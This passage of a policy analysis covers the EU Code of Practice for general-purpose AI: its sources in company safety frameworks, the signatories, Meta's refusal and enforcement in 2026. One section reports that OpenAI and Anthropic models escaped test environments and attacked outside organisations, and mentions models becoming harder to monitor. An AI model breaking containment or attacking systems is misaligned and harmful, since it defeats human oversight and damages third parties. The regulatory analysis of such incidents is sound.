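- **Ownership:** managing the risks from day to day, typically as part of running research or product development.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the risk owners and checking their work.
- **Assurance:** telling the board or another independent body whether the whole arrangement works.

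A large company is presumed to comply if it follows a more detailed model, in which the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or product development. This separation matters because someone responsible for a launch has a reason to play down a bad test result. In a legal analysis from October 2026, the European Commission relates these rules to best practices in other safety-critical industries. Those practices are a more likely source than the developers' frameworks, which had nothing as elaborate, but the analysis is not the chairs' own account of where the rules came from.

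The Code requires a search for risks that extends to fundamental rights and society as a whole. This search had only a partial precedent in developers' frameworks. OpenAI planned to look continually for new categories of catastrophic risk ("unknown unknowns"). In a later comparison of company frameworks, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no such search before release in Anthropic's policy, although the company's adversarial testing and bug bounties could help it discover new risks. It also found no formal process for identifying risks in xAI's framework. The Code suggests methods that none of the three early frameworks included in its search for new risks, such as consulting communities and surveying the public about a model's effects.

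### Where the earlier promises went further

The Code is stricter than the companies' promises on some points, but not on how often to test models. Anthropic had committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from later training and new tools. OpenAI had promised new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The Code lets developers set their own schedule for tests during development, but requires them to carry out a full assessment before release and normally to update the Model Report for their most capable models every six months.

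The Seoul companies also promised to report publicly on how they implemented their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The chairs' first draft contained almost the same exception. Under the Seoul commitments, a developer needed a reason to withhold information, while the final text requires publication only where it is necessary to manage systemic risks. The Seoul commitments still apply to the companies that made them, but they are voluntary and no regulator enforces them.

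The Code also differs from Anthropic's framework in how it treats comparisons with other companies' models. When Anthropic set its threshold, it excluded those models from the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". A competitor's release of a dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to do the same. The Code's cybersecurity commitment allows the kind of comparison Anthropic rejected, because it exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. One company's decision to publish a powerful model can therefore reduce other companies' security duties.

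### How much of the draft had a precedent

Stelling and colleagues (2025) examined the overlap more systematically in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*. For each measure under the 16 safety commitments in the third draft, they collected relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards. They found passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

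This makes it hard to argue that the draft's safety rules were foreign to the industry. But a passage only had to be relevant to count, and the researchers stressed that they were not assessing legal compliance. A company that makes internal forecasts without committing to them has a relevant practice, but it hasn't promised to give a regulator its forecasts with reasons. And if five out of more than a dozen companies have a relevant passage, the measure could still be new to most of them.

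The study cannot establish who influenced whom, because some of the frameworks available to the researchers were only weeks old and appeared after the Code's second draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which quotes company policies side by side, similarly shows which ideas are shared but not where they originated.

### Explanations for the overlap

The best evidence that the chairs deliberately borrowed from developers' frameworks is their remark, quoted in the letter published by CDT, about an approach that "many companies are already using". This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between two documents because the chairs were giving their own reason. But the remark concerns the general approach rather than any one measure, and adopting a published idea would not show that the chairs gave in to a request.

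One interpretation is that developers set the terms of their own regulation. They had decided what a safety framework looked like, and which dangers belonged in it, before the chairs wrote anything. Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophes and left misinformation, bias and toxicity to the company's other work, which was reasonable for an internal policy with a narrow purpose. A regulator who adopted the design could easily adopt that narrow focus too, and the third draft's short list of compulsory risks suggests that this may have happened. By October 2024, two weeks after drafting began, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) stated the company's view that risk governance should be "exportable". The company evidently hoped that others would adopt similar methods. Gardhouse and colleagues' concern that company discretion could weaken the rules also applies, since a framework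 written by the company depends on that discretion.

However, this interpretation cannot easily explain the requirements that developers resisted. The chairs kept external evaluation, forecasts and manipulation in the Code, and added the duty to search for other risks.

On a more favourable interpretation, the chairs turned loose promises into firm ones. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and "Risk Reports" as main sections, with notes on its safety levels in an appendix. Such changes may be improvements, but if they are not, outsiders can only complain, because the policy is voluntary. A signatory of the Code must keep measurable tiers, forecasts and reports to the AI Office however it reorganises its policy. This interpretation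 fits much of the Code, but not its terms on testing intervals and publication, where the chairs settled for less than companies had already promised. A signatory can also withdraw, though its duties under the AI Act continue.

The chairs and the companies also relied on the same outside sources. Anthropic drew partly on ARC Evals for its framework's design and partly on RAND for its security measures. Article 56 of the AI Act told the drafters to take international approaches into account. In the first draft, the chairs cited this instruction and mentioned standards developed by government AI safety institutes. The final text gives the same instruction as the legal basis for its four specified risks. The Act's preamble had already named weapons of mass destruction, including lower barriers to entry, as well as cyberattacks, problems of human control and models that copy themselves. The chairs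 could therefore have taken at least three of the four risks from the Act without using a company framework.

The Seoul commitments are an international approach, but they were not entirely separate from the developers, since the companies that accepted them had an interest in their wording. The Code seems to have taken one passage almost directly from the commitments. In Seoul, companies agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks. The Code requires signatories to describe in their Frameworks whether and how "input from external actors, including governments" affects their decisions to proceed.

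The AI Act and its preamble account for most of the risk list and the duty to report incidents, while RAND's work probably explains much of the security section. Developers' influence is most visible in the idea that each company writes its own framework, sets its own risk tiers and links safeguards to them, though METR and the governments that asked for such policies also shaped that idea.

The Code and the AI Act have since influenced safety frameworks in turn. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", the term the AI Act uses. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies, draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on existing company policies.

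### Company practice as an argument for more duties

Civil society groups also used the company frameworks, but to argue for a stricter Code. In their spring 2025 letter, they criticised the frameworks' gaps on human rights and child sexual abuse material. If the chairs justified the draft by existing practice, gaps in that practice were a reason to ask for more. The signatories also cited a list of hazards from the engineering consortium MLCommons to show that developers could identify a wider range of harms in practice. This was a good answer to the claim that only a few catastrophic risks are suitable for testing at the model level, but it did not settle whether the other harms meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

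The final text requires developers to look for those harms but lets them set their own thresholds, even for the four specified risks. On OpenAI's 2023 scale, for example, a model that helps experts create a known biological threat is a medium risk, which OpenAI would have accepted for release. A model that gives the same help to anyone with basic training in biology is a high risk. Another developer might refuse to release a model that helps even experts. Under the Code, either developer could defend its choice if its tiers were measurable and it could justify accepting the remaining risk. The AI Office can compare the Frameworks it receives and ask the more lenient company for its reasons.

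Developers' practice will also continue to affect what the Code requires. Its glossary defines "best practice" as the methods "accepted amongst providers" as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risks. Frameworks must meet the higher standard of the "state of the art", which also includes outside research, so developers cannot lower the requirement simply by agreeing to do less. But if one developer adopts a better test or a stricter safeguard, the AI Office can cite it when examining the others.

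## Which companies signed, why Meta refused, and what followed

Most of the largest Western developers signed the Code within about three weeks of its publication. Meta was the main exception. The AI Office had set no deadline for signing, but on 17 July 2025 it announced that it would publish the signatories' names on 1 August, the day before the AI Act's duties began (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025).

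### The signing decisions

The companies were cautious at first. A day after publication, Meta and Google wanted to study the text and OpenAI was still examining it, according to Stieffatre, in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. The main decisions followed quickly:

| Company | Decision |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mistral AI | Signed the whole Code, before Meta's refusal according to press reports |
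| Meta | Refused on 18 July |
| Google | Announced on 30 July that it would sign the whole Code, with reservations |
| xAI | Announced on 31 July that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter |
| Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM | Signed the whole Code |

Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals". He still feared that the AI Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. Stieffatre reports in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* that he was worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. These concerns resemble Google's requests from February, when the company also cast doubt on whether it would sign. Walker's remark therefore gives some support to the idea that changes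 to the text helped persuade Google to sign. But he did not say which changes mattered, and Google also had legal reasons to sign.

xAI rejected the two short chapters, on transparency and copyright, and accepted by far the longest. It said the rejected parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright rules "over-reach". The length of a chapter evidently mattered less to xAI than its subject. Its choice also fits the earlier reports that copyright provoked the most resistance from industry.

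Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. He also reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. These benefits put some pressure on companies, but Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline to sign.

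### Who is on the list

The Commission's first list had 26 companies, Euronews reported on 1 August 2025. By April 2026, the list had 28 full signatories plus xAI, and by September it had 21 plus xAI. The Commission had removed eight little-known signatories, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, and added one, AI Studio Delta. The Commission does not explain the removals on its page. Some of the eight may not have been developing general-purpose models, or they may have withdrawn. All the large developers stayed on the list, so it probably covers nearly as much of the market as before.

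No Chinese developer is on either list, not even Zhipu.ai, which accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. Chinese companies that place a model on the EU market therefore have to show by other means that they comply.

Apple and Hugging Face have not signed either, although both were reportedly invited to the developer workshops, where they would have had a chance to influence the text. Neither seems to have publicly explained why it did not sign. A company that does not place its own general-purpose model on the EU market has little reason to do so.

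### Meta's stated reasons

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on LinkedIn. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He objected that the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". According to City AM's *Meta*, he added that this overreach would "throttle" the development of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. He did not name any of these measures in the passages that the press quoted.

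#### Legal uncertainty

The Code leaves several things uncertain. Following it guarantees neither compliance with the AI Act nor success in a copyright case. Signatories must respect "appropriate" machine-readable opt-outs in addition to robots.txt, and they may disagree with rightsholders about which are appropriate. Under the Safety and Security chapter, a developer decides which risks beyond the four specified are systemic, and the AI Office could later disagree.

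However, most of this uncertainty comes from the AI Act and copyright law, which apply to Meta whether or not it signs. Without the Code, a developer still has to interpret the Act's vague terms, and it has no agreed text to cite. Legal uncertainty is therefore a weak general reason for refusing to sign.

A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. Signatories publicly promise things the law may not require, such as dealing with rightsholders' complaints. Rightsholders might cite a broken promise in a lawsuit even if the AI Office had decided not to act on it, and a company with many copyright disputes could reasonably want to avoid that. Kaplan did not make this argument publicly, so it is only a possible reading of what he meant.

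#### Measures beyond the AI Act

Kaplan's other reason can be checked more directly by comparing measures in the Code with the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The table relies partly on the summary of the copyright rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

| Measure in the Code | Closest duty in the AI Act | Does the Code add to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Have a copyright policy and respect opt-outs | The same, in Article 53 | Mostly detail |
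| Give rightsholders a contact point and handle their complaints | None that mentions complaints | Yes |
| Limit infringing output and prohibit infringing uses in the terms of service | A policy to comply with copyright law | Yes, unless the policy is read broadly |
| Evaluate models and assess systemic risks | The same, in Article 55 | Mostly detail |
| Use external evaluators before release, with two exceptions | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Yes |
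| Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Report them "without undue delay" | Fixed deadlines |
| Protect the model against theft | Adequate cybersecurity, in Article 55 | Mostly detail |

Kaplan was right that some measures go beyond what the Act expressly requires, but his claim that they go "far" beyond it is harder to justify. Most measures in the safety chapter only add detail to duties in Article 55. External evaluation is the best example for his view in that chapter, but the copyright rules support him better overall.

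Industry groups disagreed on this point. CCIA Europe, whose members include Meta and Google, said the new copyright measures were "outside the Act's remit". But the Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including Microsoft and Adobe, saw "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act" and better protection of trade secrets, as Stieffatre reported. The alliance was also lobbying for more time to comply, so it had little reason to praise the text's fit with the Act if its members thought the fit was poor.

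Declining to sign does not completely free a developer from such measures. The European Commission suggests that non-signatories carry out a gap analysis, in which a developer without external evaluators would have to explain why its evaluations are good enough. Meta's complaint therefore has more weight than one might expect, given that the Code is voluntary.

### What set Meta apart

Google and xAI made similar objections, yet Google signed the whole Code and xAI signed its longest chapter. Meta's stated grounds therefore don't fully explain why it refused to sign any of it. Several features of Meta's position could have mattered, but the explanations below are inferences, because Meta has not publicly given any of them as its reason.

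Meta had released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. A developer that does this cannot recall a dangerous model or see how most people use it. A promise to manage a model's risks after release is therefore harder for Meta to keep than for a company that only sells access.

But the final text made this easier, since developers have to monitor a model only in their own products. Mistral AI, which also releases models openly, signed the code. Llama was also not fully open. According to City AM, its restrictive licence let people use the models but not compete with Meta, which led critics to accuse the company of "open source washing". Such a licence might not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, in which case Meta would have had the full documentation duties anyway. In City AM's view, Meta was also becoming less open as it tried to earn money from Llama.

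The Copyright chapter has no open-source exemption, and authors had sued Meta over the books it used for training. The chapter covers the crawling of known piracy websites but not datasets from third parties, so Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice* overstates its scope by saying that the Code bans companies from training on pirated material. Authors had also sued OpenAI and Anthropic, but both companies signed. If copyright had been Meta's only problem, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did.

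Meta warned in February 2025 that it would not sign without significant changes. Signing in July would have meant either admitting that the threat was empty or presenting the new text as a success. Google managed something close to the second option, so the warning still left Meta a choice. But Meta had also campaigned against the AI Act itself. According to Engadget, it had called the Act "unpredictable" and complained in February that products get "delayed" or "watered down". Signing would have made that campaign harder to continue.

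Engadget also pointed to Meta's "anti-regulation ally in the White House", and City AM suggested that Meta might have refused as part of a push to shape AI governance on its own terms. Both ideas are plausible, but neither outlet cites anyone inside Meta.

### What the refusal implies about influence

Meta had the same kinds of access as the other large developers and still found the final code unacceptable. This is good evidence that developers did not get everything they wanted, especially because Meta gave up the advantages of signing.

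Meta's refusal to sign is not evidence that it had no effect on the code, because a threat to refuse can change a text even if the company carries it out. Suppose the chairs softened a measure because they expected five companies to reject it, and then four signed and the fifth still refused. An observer could infer from the refusal that the fifth company wanted more, but not why the chairs softened the measure. The March concessions on discrimination and copyright came soon after public warnings from Meta and Google, so it remains possible that the warnings influenced them.

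The large number of signatures is just as hard to interpret. Developers may have signed because they got the concessions they needed from the chairs, or because they feared closer scrutiny more than they disliked the text. To tell which, someone would have to ask the companies what changes persuaded them to sign, and so far they have answered only in general terms.

De Champris of CCIA said in July 2025 that signatories "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". Later events can help test this claim, which implies that Meta would be better off than its competitors once enforcement began.

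### The first year and the new powers

During the first year, the AI Office could not investigate companies, order them to change anything or fine them, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, found its approach very cooperative during this period. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he describes the change that followed.

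The powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply to signatories and other developers alike. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now:

- request information and documents
- obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk
- impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

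For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine would be €3 billion. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict a model's market access and fine a company merely for refusing to provide information.

The procedure for using these powers is still being settled. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules from October that would normally give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a limit of ten. A company under investigation would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. If the final rules keep these time limits, a developer could face a fine long after replacing the model concerned.

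### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after it gained its powers. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the office asked developers of the most advanced models how they stop "humans or AI" from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

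External evaluation was among the subjects on which developers had pressed the chairs hardest. The AI Office asked about it in its first round of questions, which suggests that the office takes the provision seriously. The questions are also broader than the Code's rule on testing before release, because they cover what a company does with the advice it receives.

The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Euractiv had previously found that many developers' summaries contained little information and that some developers had published no summary. Some signatories may have received the questions, but at least a few recipients must have been non-signatories, since neither the April nor the September list has more than 30 names.

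Virkkunen did not name any recipients. She said the Commission had not sent the safety request to every developer because it had already been in "very close dialogue" with some of them in recent months. This could be the lighter treatment the Commission had promised signatories, but she did not say that the companies left out had signed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral AI did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

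Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office now expects developers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the AI Office treats the Code's content as the standard for everyone, and signing mainly changes how a company proves compliance. He also reports that the AI Office has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The safety chairs had asked for a whistleblower channel in July 2025.

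A company that ignores one of these requests can expect another, and after that a fine for not answering.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the question of research

The first test of these powers involves two companies that signed the whole Code. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies.

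Five days later, Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily provided documents insufficient, according to the summary of the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Constantin (2026) also noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed the Act's reach.

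In November, the Commission asked for more information, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

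*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or in January. In reply, a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. Formal proceedings had therefore not begun by 6 December.

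The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research. The incidents happened during tests, so the companies could argue the exemption applies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this view somewhat, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release or use.

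The Code's signatories promise to assess risks throughout development, and loss of control is one of the four risks they must always assess. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore find it awkward to argue that the AI Office has no authority over what happens during testing. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, so a court might accept the exemption even if the company had broken a promise in the Code.

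These events give only limited support to de Champris's claim. Two signatories are closer to a formal investigation than Meta appears to be, but that is because of what their models did. The AI Office could have asked a non-signatory the same questions, and signing doesn't protect a company from them.

### Meta's position in December 2026

Meta does not seem to have changed its mind. It was not on the Commission's list in September, and no signature had been reported by 6 December. The Commission has announced no proceedings against Meta under the rules for general-purpose models. It is not publicly known whether Meta received one of the August requests or has given the AI Office a gap analysis.

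Meta has accepted other voluntary commitments since its refusal. In August 2026 it agreed to the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content, as De Biase (2026) reports in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*. That code covers different duties from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and agreeing to it does not replace signing the Code of Practice. At the end of September, Meta joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House pact that includes independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the US approach as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

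Both decisions make it less likely that Meta refused the Code because it dislikes voluntary rules or EU codes in general. The US pact also suggests that Meta can accept some form of outside checking. Meta may object to particular measures in the Code, or to its connection to the AI Act, which carries large fines, though the labelling code also helps companies comply with the Act. Meta hasn't publicly explained why it treated the Code differently.

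Κωστάκη (2026) reports in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* that on 30 November the Commission confirmed Meta had informed it of the coming EU release of its AI agent Muse. According to the same report, the Commission was ready to accept commitments from Meta in an investigation under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. If Muse runs on a new general-purpose model, Meta will have to show how that model complies with the AI Act without relying on the Code. Outsiders would then have their first chance to see how the AI Office treats a large developer that refused to sign.

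### Who interprets the Code now

The text of the Code has not changed since July 2025, but companies and officials are still working out what it requires. Outsiders have less say in interpreting the Code than they had in drafting it.

| Channel | Role | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Company documents | Explain how a company applies the Code | The company; the AI Office receives the full Frameworks and Model Reports |
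| Analyses published by the Commission | Recommend how to read particular commitments | The Commission and the analysts |
| Signatory Taskforce | Discusses how to apply the Code | Signatories and the AI Office |
| AI Board | Coordinates between member states | Member states and the Commission |
| Advisory Forum | Gives advice on the AI Act | Business, civil society and other groups |
| Scientific Panel | Gives technical advice | Independent experts |
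| Review of the Code | Can change the text | The AI Office; signatories decide whether to sign the new version |

#### Company documents and official analyses

Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. A company has to decide what each measure in the Code means before it can claim to follow it. If several large developers interpret a measure the same way and the AI Office does not object, their interpretation may become the accepted one.

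Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what counts as "safe", when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism is partly right. The Code makes a developer justify its acceptance criteria to the AI Office, so officials can see some of the choices, but the public sees at most a summary.

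The Commission has begun to publish its own interpretations. Its October 2026 analysis of Commitment 8 derives a checklist for companies from the wording, context and purpose of the rules. The checklist isn't binding, but a company that departs from it should expect questions. This kind of analysis can make a vague commitment more or less demanding without a new round of drafting, and the people who would object to a weaker reading have no formal part in writing the analysis.

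#### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office set up the Signatory Taskforce in early 2026 to help companies apply the Code consistently. The Code had 29 signatories when the taskforce began, according to the newsletter report *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. Only signatories can join, and most have, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The AI Office chairs the meetings, and a public document lists the members and the rules of procedure.

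CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that participants at the meeting, held on 17 July 2026, discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in company frameworks. Such a clause lets a developer go ahead with a more capable model if a competitor has already released one that may be unsafe. For example, a company that would normally stop if its model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack might continue if a rival's model already gave the same help. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

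The AI Office accepted that marginal-risk clauses have a place, but only in exceptional cases. Anthropic's 2023 policy had rejected the comparisons with competitors that these clauses involve. How often companies can rely on the clauses will depend on what counts as exceptional, which signatories are discussing with the AI Office in a group that their critics cannot join.

On copyright, the AI Office told the same meeting that developers are expected to publish how they identify and respect opt-outs, in addition to informing rightsholders about their crawlers. Rightsholders had protested in 2025 about losing public information of this kind. The AI Office's interpretation favoured them, although the meeting was closed and they were not present.

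The Taskforce resembles the developer workshops of 2024 and 2025, but it exists to apply a finished text, so it has less room to change the rules. Unlike the workshops, it is open only to signatories, so Meta has no seat even though it took part in the drafting. Non-signatories may still have to compare their practices with a Code that their competitors are helping to interpret.

#### Where civil society has a voice

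Civil society is officially represented mainly through the Advisory Forum. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members elected two co-chairs, according to Uuk. One is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, who had criticised the treatment of fundamental rights in the Code's drafts. The other, Catarina Santos Nunes, comes from a Portuguese AI analytics company and represents commercial views. The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work, but the Forum advises on the whole AI Act and has no special role in interpreting the Code. The Scientific Panel can give the AI Office technical advice that does not come from developers. It met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

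Outside critics also continue to press the EU. In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French organisation CeSIA, together with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to enforce the Act and the Code in full. They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check those declarations. Martino Lena mentions a more direct form of checking proposed by Hungary, which would place EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

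#### The review due by 2027

The AI Office's first review of the Code is due by summer 2027. The Office may propose changes in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the rules, and it may choose a "streamlined process". The Commission has promised to share any new text with signatories for their consideration. It has not made a similar promise to rightsholders, civil society or the other participants in the original drafting, although nothing prevents it from consulting them.

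Developers would have to sign again to accept any stricter rules, such as those Torchio and Goodger recommend, and they can refuse. The AI Office will face much the same problem as in 2025, since fewer companies might sign a stricter text. Its position is stronger in one respect, because it can now investigate and fine companies that have no adequate alternative to the Code.
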